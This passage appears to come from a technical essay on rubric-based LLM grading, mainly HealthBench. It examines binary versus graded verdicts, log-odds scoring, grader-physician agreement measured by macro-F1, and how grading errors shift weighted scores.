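Conjunctive rules also make a score more sensitive to grader errors. Vidgen and colleagues compared their grader with human experts on 747 verdicts and found that it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that responses had met. At that rate, a run that meets all four of its criteria has a 7% chance of failing under all-pass scoring, if the errors are independent. A single error would reduce that run's score to zero, whereas partial credit with equal weights would lower it by a quarter.

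*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a less strict gate. Its grader scores each essential criterion between 0 and 1. The reward is zero if any score is below 0.5, or if two or more are at least 0.5 but below 1. One partly met essential criterion is therefore acceptable, so a slightly harsh verdict on an otherwise perfect response doesn't reduce the reward to zero.

Gates are safest for failures that a program can detect, such as an altered test file. A grader has to interpret most medical criteria. A cap is often better for these, because a wrong verdict then removes only part of the score.

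For HealthBench, someone would first have to decide which criteria are essential. A score that passes only responses meeting every criterion would be close to meaningless, since some rubrics have 48 criteria and many of those are optional improvements. Treating every 10-point criterion as essential would be simple, but the physicians chose those points to be added together. A physician who gave 10 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance probably meant that nothing else could replace it, while one who gave 10 points for a thorough explanation may only have meant that it was very useful.

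## Is a met or not-met verdict better than a graded one?

Many responses only partly meet a criterion. The insulin rubric gives 7 points for instructions on monitoring safety. If an answer told the woman when to check her blood sugar but not how to recognize when it is too low, a grader choosing between met and not met would have to award all 7 points or none. With a graded verdict, which has more than two levels, the grader could award some of the points.

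HealthBench's grading prompt counts a criterion as met only if the response satisfies every part of it. An answer that did half of what each positive criterion requires would score 0, the same as a blank reply. On penalty criteria the rule helps the response, which loses no points for a fault that is only partly present.

With graded verdicts, the score doesn't depend on where the grader draws the line between met and not met. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the grader scores each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present), and the points count in proportion. The rubric has positive criteria worth 10 and 5 points and a 10-point penalty. The grader scores them 4, 2 and 3, so the response earns 10 + 2.5 − 7.5 = 5 of 15 points, or 0.33.

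| Lowest level that counts as met | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partially present | 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 | 0.33 |
| 3, substantially present | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| 4, fully present | 10 | 0.67 |

The strictest line gives the highest score here because it forgives the penalty.

Met/not-met verdicts can also hide disagreements about partial success, because graders can differ on how fully a response must satisfy a criterion to count as meeting it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI graders agreed with human experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts considered a criterion unmet, but less often when the experts considered it met. The paper suggests that the models were stricter about partly met criteria.

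### Splitting a criterion

Designers can keep yes-or-no verdicts and still record partial success by splitting a criterion. The monitoring criterion could become three criteria, worth 3 points for when to check blood sugar, 2 for the signs of low blood sugar and 2 for carrying glucose. The incomplete answer would then earn 3 of the 7 points if it mentioned only the checks. Developers could also see what it left out, which they couldn't learn from a verdict of "partially met". A single wrong verdict would change the total by at most 3 points instead of 7.

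The drawback of splitting criteria is that it requires more verdicts. Splitting every HealthBench criterion into three would raise the number per model from 48,562 to 145,686. Some qualities, such as a reassuring tone, also don't divide into separate facts that a grader can look for.

Some evidence suggests that splitting broad criteria makes verdicts more reliable. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a method by Mallinar and colleagues that turns broad ratings into yes-or-no criteria and significantly improves agreement between raters. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, describes another method that splits coarse criteria and makes graders more accurate. That method also removes overlapping and conflicting criteria, so splitting may explain only part of the improvement.

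Adding criteria helps only if good answers meet them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), going from two handwritten checks to six raised the share of flawed outputs caught from 52.1% to 100%, and the grader still passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With checks written by a model, going from four to eight cut the share of correct outputs that passed from 20.8% to 2.1%. These checks added new requirements instead of dividing old ones, but an expert who splits a criterion could easily add one by accident.

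### Do graders agree more on two levels than on three?

The best-known evidence for yes-or-no verdicts comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Graders mark each criterion "satisfied" (1), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "not satisfied" (0). Nine experts graded 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with those of three AI graders.

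Macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grading levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the same direction in *DRBench Pro*, another benchmark for research agents. They compared three AI graders with human labels on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports.

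| Grader | Macro-F1, two levels | Macro-F1, three levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 | 0.235 |

However, people and models in both studies chose among three levels rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts, and the researchers later merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". Merging removes every disagreement between those two levels and creates no new ones, so the share of matching verdicts can only rise or stay the same.

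Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts.

| Expert's verdict | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partially | Grader: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Partially satisfied (25) | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Not satisfied (25) | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The grader matches the expert on 63 verdicts. The F1 scores for the three levels are 0.78, 0.33 and 0.60, for a macro-F1 of 0.57. Merging the three levels into two removes 15 disagreements, so the grader matches the expert on 78 verdicts. Both F1 scores and the macro-F1 are then 0.78. The 0.21 gap in macro-F1 is about as large as the gap in ResearchRubrics, although neither the grader nor the expert graded anything differently.

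Part of the gap is due to the number of levels. A grader that guessed at random, using each level as often as the grader in the example does, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The rest of the gap comes from the grader confusing "partially" with "not satisfied", which no longer counts as an error once the two are merged.

Merging "partially" and "not satisfied" doesn't change the "satisfied" class, so the F1 score for "satisfied" stays the same and can be used to estimate how well the graders in DRBench Pro handled the other two levels. If the two classes left after merging had about equal F1 scores, the average F1 score for "partially" and "not satisfied" was roughly 0.76 for Gemini, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.51 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was better than Qwen at recognizing fully satisfied criteria but much worse at telling partial coverage from none.

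The two studies are therefore good evidence that AI graders are unreliable at the middle level, but they don't show that asking for a yes or no produces better verdicts. People can agree on grades that include a middle level. In DRBench Pro, two people independently labeled each criterion on three levels, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Huang and colleagues had defined "partially satisfied" as covering a substantive part of the requirement but omitting an essential detail or qualification. Their criteria may also be easier to grade than most, since each one asks about a single relationship between two Wikipedia topics.

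The claim about discriminative power also has little support. ResearchRubrics ranks three agents in the same order with either format.

| Agent | Score with three levels | Score with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

Three agents are too few to show that a partial verdict adds nothing. Because a partial verdict counts half, the differences between the columns imply that Gemini partly satisfied criteria worth at least 12% of the available points, and Perplexity partly satisfied criteria worth at least 16%.

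### Giving graders the same criteria in different formats

A fairer comparison changes what the grader is asked, not just how the score is calculated. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* presented the same checks as a yes-or-no list, as a paragraph to consider as a whole, or as ratings from 1 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. The content of the checks mattered far more than their format, except on RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for whether a response is faithful to its sources. On that dataset, going from three checks to ten cut the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 percentage points, but 75% of them passed when the grader read the same ten checks as a paragraph. The effect of the pass mark on the 1-to-5 scale also varied by grader.

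In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, so adding levels didn't steadily raise or lower agreement. Li and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no verdicts, but they cite earlier research in which people rated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones.

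Comparisons between formats also depend on whether near misses count. In a test of the Autorubric software by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right level on four graded qualities only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It was right 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion. Agreement on the naturalness of the writing was 0.719 using a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones, while agreement on factual accuracy was 0.642 using ordinary kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats by these figures because both the formulas and the qualities differ.

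AI graders can also be consistently harsher than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI graders with human ratings on seven sets of mostly graded criteria. On all seven, the AI graders agreed more with each other than with the people. On essays by English learners, three language models matched the human rating 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for individual human raters measured against their colleagues. The models mostly gave lower ratings. A grader that rated every essay exactly one level too low would never match the human rating, but it would put the essays in the same order, so its ratings could be used to compare essays but not to decide which ones pass.

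### Using the grader's confidence

A language model chooses its answer by assigning probabilities to possible next words. It might answer "yes" with a probability of 51% or 99%, but both become the same met verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tests whether keeping the probabilities leads to better rankings. It scores response i on criterion k by the log-odds:

D_ik = log P(yes) − log P(no)

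If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a probability of 0.6 for "yes" gives a score of 0.4, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.99 gives 4.6. The score is negative when "no" is more likely. A response's total, R_i, is its average score over K criteria.

Log-odds measure the grader's confidence that a response meets a criterion, not how fully the response meets it. For example, a grader can be certain that a response covers exactly half of what the criterion requires.

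The scores also give criteria unequal influence. The gain of a criterion, Δ_k, is the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 20 for one criterion and 5 for another, meeting the one with the larger gain typically raises the total four times as much, even with equal weights. Each score can be written as

D_ik = a_k + Δ_k × Y_ik + e_ik

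Here Y_ik is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, a_k is the average score of responses that don't meet it, and e_ik is the remaining error. The difference between two totals, R_i − R_j, is then the sum of three terms:

B = (mean gain) × (criteria met by i − criteria met by j) / K

G = sum of (Δ_k − mean gain) × (Y_ik − Y_jk) / K

E = sum of (e_ik − e_jk) / K

B favors the response that meets more criteria. G comes from the unequal gains and can favor either response, and E is noise.

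Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5, for a mean of 10. Response i meets only the two 5-gain criteria, and response j meets only the 20-gain one. B is 10/3, or 3.3, in favor of i, and G is (−5 − 5 − 10)/3, or −6.7. Without noise, the difference is B + G, or −3.3, so j ranks higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

The researchers tested this on PointRubric, a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each question has six criteria and four responses of deliberately different quality. When the small language model Mistral-7B was the grader, log-odds ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly if G favored the better response, but only 86.44% if G favored the worse one.

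Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the researchers used the true labels to rescale them. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. The researchers' own method limits extreme scores instead. It splits all scores for a question into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median.

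The table gives the percentage of groups that each method ranked entirely correctly, with equal weights. RubricHub-6 is a harder dataset, with six responses per question and 16 criteria.

| Score for each criterion | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met or not met | 31.41 | 62.83 | 2.30 | 17.17 |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.58 | 85.13 | 13.45 | 36.11 |
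| Log-odds | 75.30 | 84.89 | 14.87 | 36.99 |
| Log-odds, limited | 77.22 | 85.37 | 16.11 | 42.12 |

### How ties affect the comparison

Most of the gap between 31.41% and 75.30% comes from ties. Six equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only seven different totals, so responses often tie. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* counts a group as correct only if every response that meets more criteria gets a strictly higher total than every response that meets fewer. If one response meets four criteria and another meets three, a single wrong verdict can produce a tie, and the whole group then counts as an error.

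About 94% of Mistral's probabilities on PointRubric were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so adding them up gives nearly the same total as counting "yes" verdicts. Whenever the count put two responses in the wrong order, the probabilities did too. The improvement from 31.41% to 74.58% must therefore come from tiny differences in the summed probabilities that broke ties in the count.

Yes-or-no verdicts ranked 74.11% of individual pairs correctly, and probabilities ranked 93.45% correctly. Even if all the pairs that yes-or-no verdicts didn't rank correctly were ties, and each counted as half correct, those verdicts would reach only 87.06%. With Qwen, the stronger grader, the same calculation gives at most 95.51%, against 96.88% for probabilities, so the stronger grader loses much less accuracy by answering only yes or no.

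The cutoff between "yes" and "no" may also be in the wrong place. Mistral still ranked 74.58% of the PointRubric groups correctly when its negative log-odds were replaced with zero. Replacing the positive ones instead cut this to 32.37%. Mistral seems to answer "yes" too readily, so the useful information is in how confident each "yes" is. For Qwen, the negative scores mattered more.

These results don't show that graded verdicts are better at capturing partly met criteria. The correct order on PointRubric comes from GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts, so a grader that reproduced them all would rank every group correctly without giving partial credit. Xie and colleagues audited 600 of those verdicts and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by points. They disagreed mostly on softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

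Weights can also break some ties, but not all. In the rubric with criteria worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets only the 5-point criterion ties with one that meets only the 3-point and 2-point criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proves that item-response scoring can separate such responses.

Some ties are correct, because two responses can be equally good. Continuous scores almost never tie, so *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the scores tie about as often as human judgments do.

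### What the test of official weights shows

In the main results of the reward-gain study, the correct order of responses depends on how many criteria each one meets, which assumes that all criteria matter equally. The study's test of weights instead bases the correct order on PointRubric's official weights, which give 3 points to each of the two mandatory criteria and 1 point to each of the other four. Surprisingly, the official weights did worse than equal weights in some settings of this test, although they should have an advantage because they define the correct order.

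No decline exceeded one percentage point, or five of the 521 groups. With log-odds, a weight multiplies the criterion's gain, so tripling a criterion whose gain is already large can give it too much influence. With yes-or-no verdicts, official weights improved the results for both graders, from 30.71% to 32.05% and from 56.81% to 58.54%. Totals between 0 and 10 probably tie less often than counts between 0 and 6. The test can't show whether a mandatory criterion deserves three times as many points, because the correct order is based on the assumption that it does.

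### Choosing a format

Yes-or-no verdicts are best for facts and serious faults that an expert may need to check, such as whether a reply told someone to call an ambulance. They also suit gates. For qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity, a few levels, each defined in writing, make more sense, provided that people can apply them consistently and the grader agrees with those people on the middle levels.

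Continuous scores are most useful for ranking several responses to the same prompt, especially in training. The reward-gain study trained Mistral-7B on groups of eight responses, comparing each response's score with the group's average. If all eight tie, the model learns nothing from their scores. Training raised its writing-test score from 43.32 to 45.83 with log-odds, 48.53 with probabilities and 52.24 with limited log-odds. The study didn't include a model trained on yes-or-no verdicts, so the size of the advantage over them is unknown.

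Designers can also combine the two formats. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules first and breaks ties with scores from 0 to 100 on broader principles. About 41% of pairs tied on the hard rules. In 58% to 59% of those ties, the response that the benchmark preferred scored higher on the principles. Compared with breaking ties at random, this adds only about 3.5 percentage points to accuracy over all pairs.

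Ties between individual responses hardly matter for HealthBench's leaderboard, which averages scores over thousands of conversations. Giving no credit for partial success matters more because it consistently lowers the scores of models that often give incomplete advice. OpenAI could measure this effect by having physicians and GPT-4.1 regrade a sample of responses using three clearly defined levels.

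## What does a meta-evaluation of binary verdicts measure?

OpenAI argues that GPT-4.1 can grade HealthBench because the model's verdicts match physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians' verdicts match each other. The evidence is a file of physician verdicts on a fixed set of responses. The strength of that evidence depends on which criteria the physicians marked, how the agreement measure treats the rarer verdict, and how often two physicians agree.

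### What the file contains

The file contains 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. A case is one response to one conversation, paired with one criterion. Of these cases, 94.1% have verdicts from exactly two physicians, and none has more than five verdicts. Physicians chose "met" in 77.0% of verdicts.

Each record contains the mark, the case it belongs to, an anonymous number for the physician, and labels such as the conversation's theme, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. It has no point weight and no overall physician score for the response. The marks cover too little of each rubric for anyone to calculate such a score. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 200 responses with such marks and found between one and three marked criteria for each, while the median HealthBench rubric has 11 criteria.

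Some of the 34 consensus criteria share their wording, so the file tests graders on only 30 different texts.

### Macro-F1 and its baselines

For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians share. Recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the correct "met" verdicts, FP the wrong ones, and FN the criteria that the grader should have marked met but didn't. The same formula gives an F1 score for "not met", with the two verdicts swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

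Suppose a grader always answers "met" without reading the response. Its precision for "met" is 0.77 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for "met" is 1.54/1.77, or 0.87. It never answers "not met", so its F1 for "not met" is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.435. Its accuracy would be 77%, which could look good if reported alone.

Random guessing does slightly better. A grader that answers "met" 77% of the time, regardless of the response, has an F1 of 0.77 for "met" and 0.23 for "not met", for a macro-F1 of 0.50. No other guessing rate scores higher. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 is clearly better than guessing, but closer to 0.50 than to 1.

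### How well physicians agree

Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, 1,000 cases would look like this:

| Physicians' marks | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both met | 658 |
| Both not met | 117 |
| One of each | 225 |

Treating one physician as the grader and the other as the reference gives an F1 of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met". Their macro-F1 is 0.68, a little below GPT-4.1's. Most of their agreement is on "met" verdicts. When one marks a criterion "not met", the other does so only about half the time.

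In 2026, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples and found almost the same figures. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.707, and the physicians' was 0.681. Agreement among physicians varies by theme, from 0.57 to 0.73.

A grader can score above 0.68 without having better clinical judgment than a physician. Every physician reads some cases unusually, so two physicians can disagree because of either one's unusual readings. A grader that always gave the most common reading would disagree with a physician only when that physician's reading was unusual.

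Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects a ceiling set by physician disagreement. The table allows a rough estimate of that ceiling. An ideal grader would be right on all 775 cases where the physicians agree. On the other 225, any answer would match one physician and contradict the other. With each physician's mark counted separately, the ideal grader's macro-F1 would be 0.80 if it marked every split case met and 0.86 if it marked them all not met.

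Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the gap between 0.709 and a perfect score. A better grader could still gain 0.10 to 0.15, so a score equal to the physicians' own agreement shouldn't be taken as the best possible.

Macro-F1 also depends on how common each verdict is, so comparing it across datasets is risky. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians did. Yet Hisada and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.756 for them, which is that high because "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

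### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the physicians' verdicts into three parts. The criterion explains 15.8%, since responses meet some criteria much more often than others. The physician explains only 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case.

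That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses that physicians agree on, as when one response refers a patient to emergency care and another doesn't. The total variance is about 0.18. If two marks on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60% of the total variance, and differences between responses graded on the same criterion make up roughly 20%.

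Which criterion physicians were grading explained at most 7% of the variance in their disagreement. They split 19.2% of the time on criteria about hedging (expressing the right amount of uncertainty), 25.8% on emergency referrals and 30.0% on asking the user for missing information. Criteria that call for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Statistical models that used the text of the conversation, response and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

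Missing information had a clearer effect. For some conversations, physicians had separately labeled whether there was uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it. Uncertainty is resolvable if, for example, a question about a child's medicine leaves out the child's weight, and irreducible if there is no clear medical answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
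|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Resolvable uncertainty raises the odds of disagreement among physicians by a factor of 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty has no detectable effect. Apparently, physicians can agree on whether a response handles an open medical question well, but they make different assumptions to fill gaps in a conversation. In a separate set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

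Writing more complete conversations would probably reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because the uncertainty labels explain about 3% of it. The finding may also not apply to other themes, because the cases in the table may all come from the hedging theme. Their overall split rate is 19.2%, exactly the rate for hedging.

Some of the remaining disagreement could come from individual physicians judging the same case differently at different times. No physician marked the same case twice, so the file has no data on how often this would happen. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw a borderline sample a second time repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

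### Choosing a reference for the grader

When experts disagree, the choice of reference can change the result substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Inspect Evals uses the physician majority for its version of the HealthBench test. That works well with three or more physicians, but most splits in this file are one against one, so they have no majority.

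Another approach is to test whether a grader does as well as individual physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians mark responses to 159 questions and used their majority verdict as the reference. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet on a small test, because fewer verdicts mean a wider interval.

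Researchers can also remove the ambiguity before they test the grader. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, did this for RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labeled criteria for research reports and records of coding sessions. They dropped about 6% of the original criteria, such as those that depended on taste or asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. Two groups then labeled each criterion independently, and the researchers rechecked their disagreements.

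The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. The kappa for HealthBench's physicians is only about 0.36, based on how often they disagreed and how often they gave a "met" verdict.

RuVerBench scores graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a grader that always answers "met" scores 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, about the same as human labelers, who scored 94.5% against the final labels. On coding sessions, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and human labelers scored 90.5%.

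These results show that strong graders can check clear criteria almost as well as trained people, even when a coding record is tens of thousands of words long. Peng and colleagues had removed unclear criteria, so the results don't show how well graders handle those. HealthBench's file is a harder and messier test, but it is closer to what grading involves when physicians write the rubric.

### The direction of a grader's errors

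Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Graders were too lenient when they accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion, and too strict when they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

A grader's strictness can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions but more permissive on research reports. The effect of a prompt can also depend on the grader. On coding sessions, an instruction to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

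On HealthBench's own data, newer graders differ mainly in how readily they give a verdict of "met". Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five of them on 6,853 cases before choosing one to evaluate an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers the cases where the physicians agreed. They marked 85.2% of these as met. The last two columns are calculated from that share and Ren's sensitivity and specificity figures.

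| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 0.64 |

GPT-5 ties for first of the five models on balanced accuracy but comes last on macro-F1. It identifies more of the unmet criteria than any other model, but it also marks 30% of the met criteria as not met. Because met criteria are much more common than unmet ones, only about a third of its "not met" verdicts are right. This greatly lowers its macro-F1 but not its balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common met and unmet criteria are.

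Llama-4 Maverick and Nemotron do better on macro-F1, although Maverick misses more than half of the unmet criteria. A developer who wants to catch bad medical advice might reasonably choose a grader other than the one with the highest macro-F1. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was only 3.8 percentage points below the physicians' rate, compared with almost 19 points for GPT-5.

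None of the summary measures shows the direction of the errors. In the table, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-5 would give most responses lower scores. Inspect Evals' maintainers found no statistically significant difference among three graders on the HealthBench test, so they kept GPT-4o-mini as the default despite its age. Their finding is only mildly reassuring, because the graders' errors could still run in different directions.

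Graders from autumn 2026 still often disagree with physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on 406 HealthBench criteria, using the physician majority as the reference. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.4%. Jev, a specialized classifier that costs a small fraction as much to run, matched it 77.1% of the time. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of responses that met all their criteria and responses that failed them all, so always answering "met" would have scored only around 50%.

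Models tend to make the same mistakes, so another model is an imperfect substitute for physicians when checking a grader, even though physicians are expensive. When a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, was confidently wrong on HealthBench, the three language models gave the same answer 44.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch estimate that this would have been 24.8% if the errors were independent.

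Peng and colleagues emphasize how different their three top graders' errors were, but the graders probably share blind spots too. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. If overlap means the errors two graders have in common as a percentage of all errors made by either, two independent graders that each erred on 8% of criteria would overlap by only about 4%.

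### Criteria that the physicians never marked

HealthBench's scores depend mostly on conversation-specific criteria, which the physicians' file doesn't cover. These criteria often name a single fact, whereas consensus criteria describe general behavior and can be as long as 481 words. The file therefore can't be used to determine whether GPT-4.1 is better at checking a single fact than at judging whether a response hedges appropriately, or worse when the fact is obscure.

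The meta-evaluation also provides little evidence about how well graders handle penalties. All 34 consensus criteria have positive weights in the version that Rao and Callison-Burch used, whereas about a third of the conversation-specific criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample are penalties. OpenAI's usual prompt shows the grader the criterion's points, including any minus sign, but a grader's agreement on positive criteria doesn't prove that it marks faults correctly.

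Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI summaries. Among the summaries whose rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, GPT-4.1 judged that 22.2% contained one. They also compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with HealthBench's existing physician marks on 3,000 examples and found that it still performed as OpenAI had reported. But no physician checked its verdicts on the AI summaries, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

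The responses in the file are fixed as well, and agreement can depend on which model wrote them. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians who had each marked the same 82,500 criteria on ClinConsensus. The groups' macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even if a grader passed a test on older responses, a newer model's responses may be harder to grade.

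ClinConsensus does test graders on complete rubrics. GPT-5.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.759 against the two physician groups, slightly below the 0.777 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A grader trained for this task reached 0.826. But the benchmark has no weights or penalties, so these results leave the same gaps for HealthBench.

Hisada and colleagues come closest to filling these gaps. Two physicians marked 997 criteria from 77 complete rubrics, including conversation-specific criteria and penalties, and a group led by physicians resolved their disagreements. Because the set keeps the point weights, the researchers could compare overall scores as well as verdicts.

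Nine recent grader setups had macro-F1 scores from 0.795 (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off), all higher than the 0.756 between the two physicians. That comparison favors the graders, because they were scored against resolved labels, while each physician was scored against the other's unresolved labels. Against the resolved labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, but those labels were based on their own marks, which gave them an advantage.

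The same researchers also tested graders in English on 52 HealthBench conversations from OpenAI's file. The graders' macro-F1 was only 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. The two tests differ in language, criteria and how they handle disagreement, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop, but a grader's macro-F1 evidently depends on the test as well as the grader.

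A similar test for the original HealthBench wouldn't be expensive. Hisada and colleagues paid about 860,000 yen for 80 conversations. They planned an hour of physician time per conversation, which covered adapting the rubric and two independent reviews.

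## How do grading mistakes carry into the weighted score?

HealthBench's meta-evaluation counts wrong verdicts, but the published score is calculated from points. Working out how those errors affect the score requires three rates for each criterion: the grader's sensitivity a, its specificity b, and the share t of responses that truly meet the criterion.

The grader rightly marks a × t of all responses as met and wrongly marks another (1 − b) × (1 − t), so the overall rate of "met" verdicts is

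m = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1) × t

The expected score from this grader is the sum of each criterion's m times its point weight, divided by the total positive points.

### Two models and one grader

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.8 for every criterion, so m = 0.2 + 0.7t. The rubric has 20 positive points and one penalty of −8. Model X meets each positive criterion in 50% of its responses and commits the penalized fault in 10%. Model Y meets each positive criterion in 80% of its responses and commits the fault in 5%.

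| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria, true rate | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Positive criteria, rate marked met | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Penalty, true rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Penalty, rate marked met | 0.27 | 0.235 |
| True score | (10 − 0.8)/20 = 0.46 | (16 − 0.4)/20 = 0.78 |
| Observed score | (11 − 2.16)/20 = 0.442 | (15.2 − 1.88)/20 = 0.666 |

The gap between the models shrinks from 0.32 to 0.224. Nearly all of this comes from Y, because the stronger model has earned more points that it can lose to false "not met" verdicts. On the positive criteria, X gains 2 points per response from false "met" verdicts and loses 1 from false "not met" verdicts, while Y gains only 0.8 and loses 1.6. False "met" verdicts on the penalty lower each model's score by about 1.5 points.

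If the error rates are the same for all criteria and models, the observed score is a straight-line function of the true one:

observed = (1 − b) × (P − N)/P + (a + b − 1) × true

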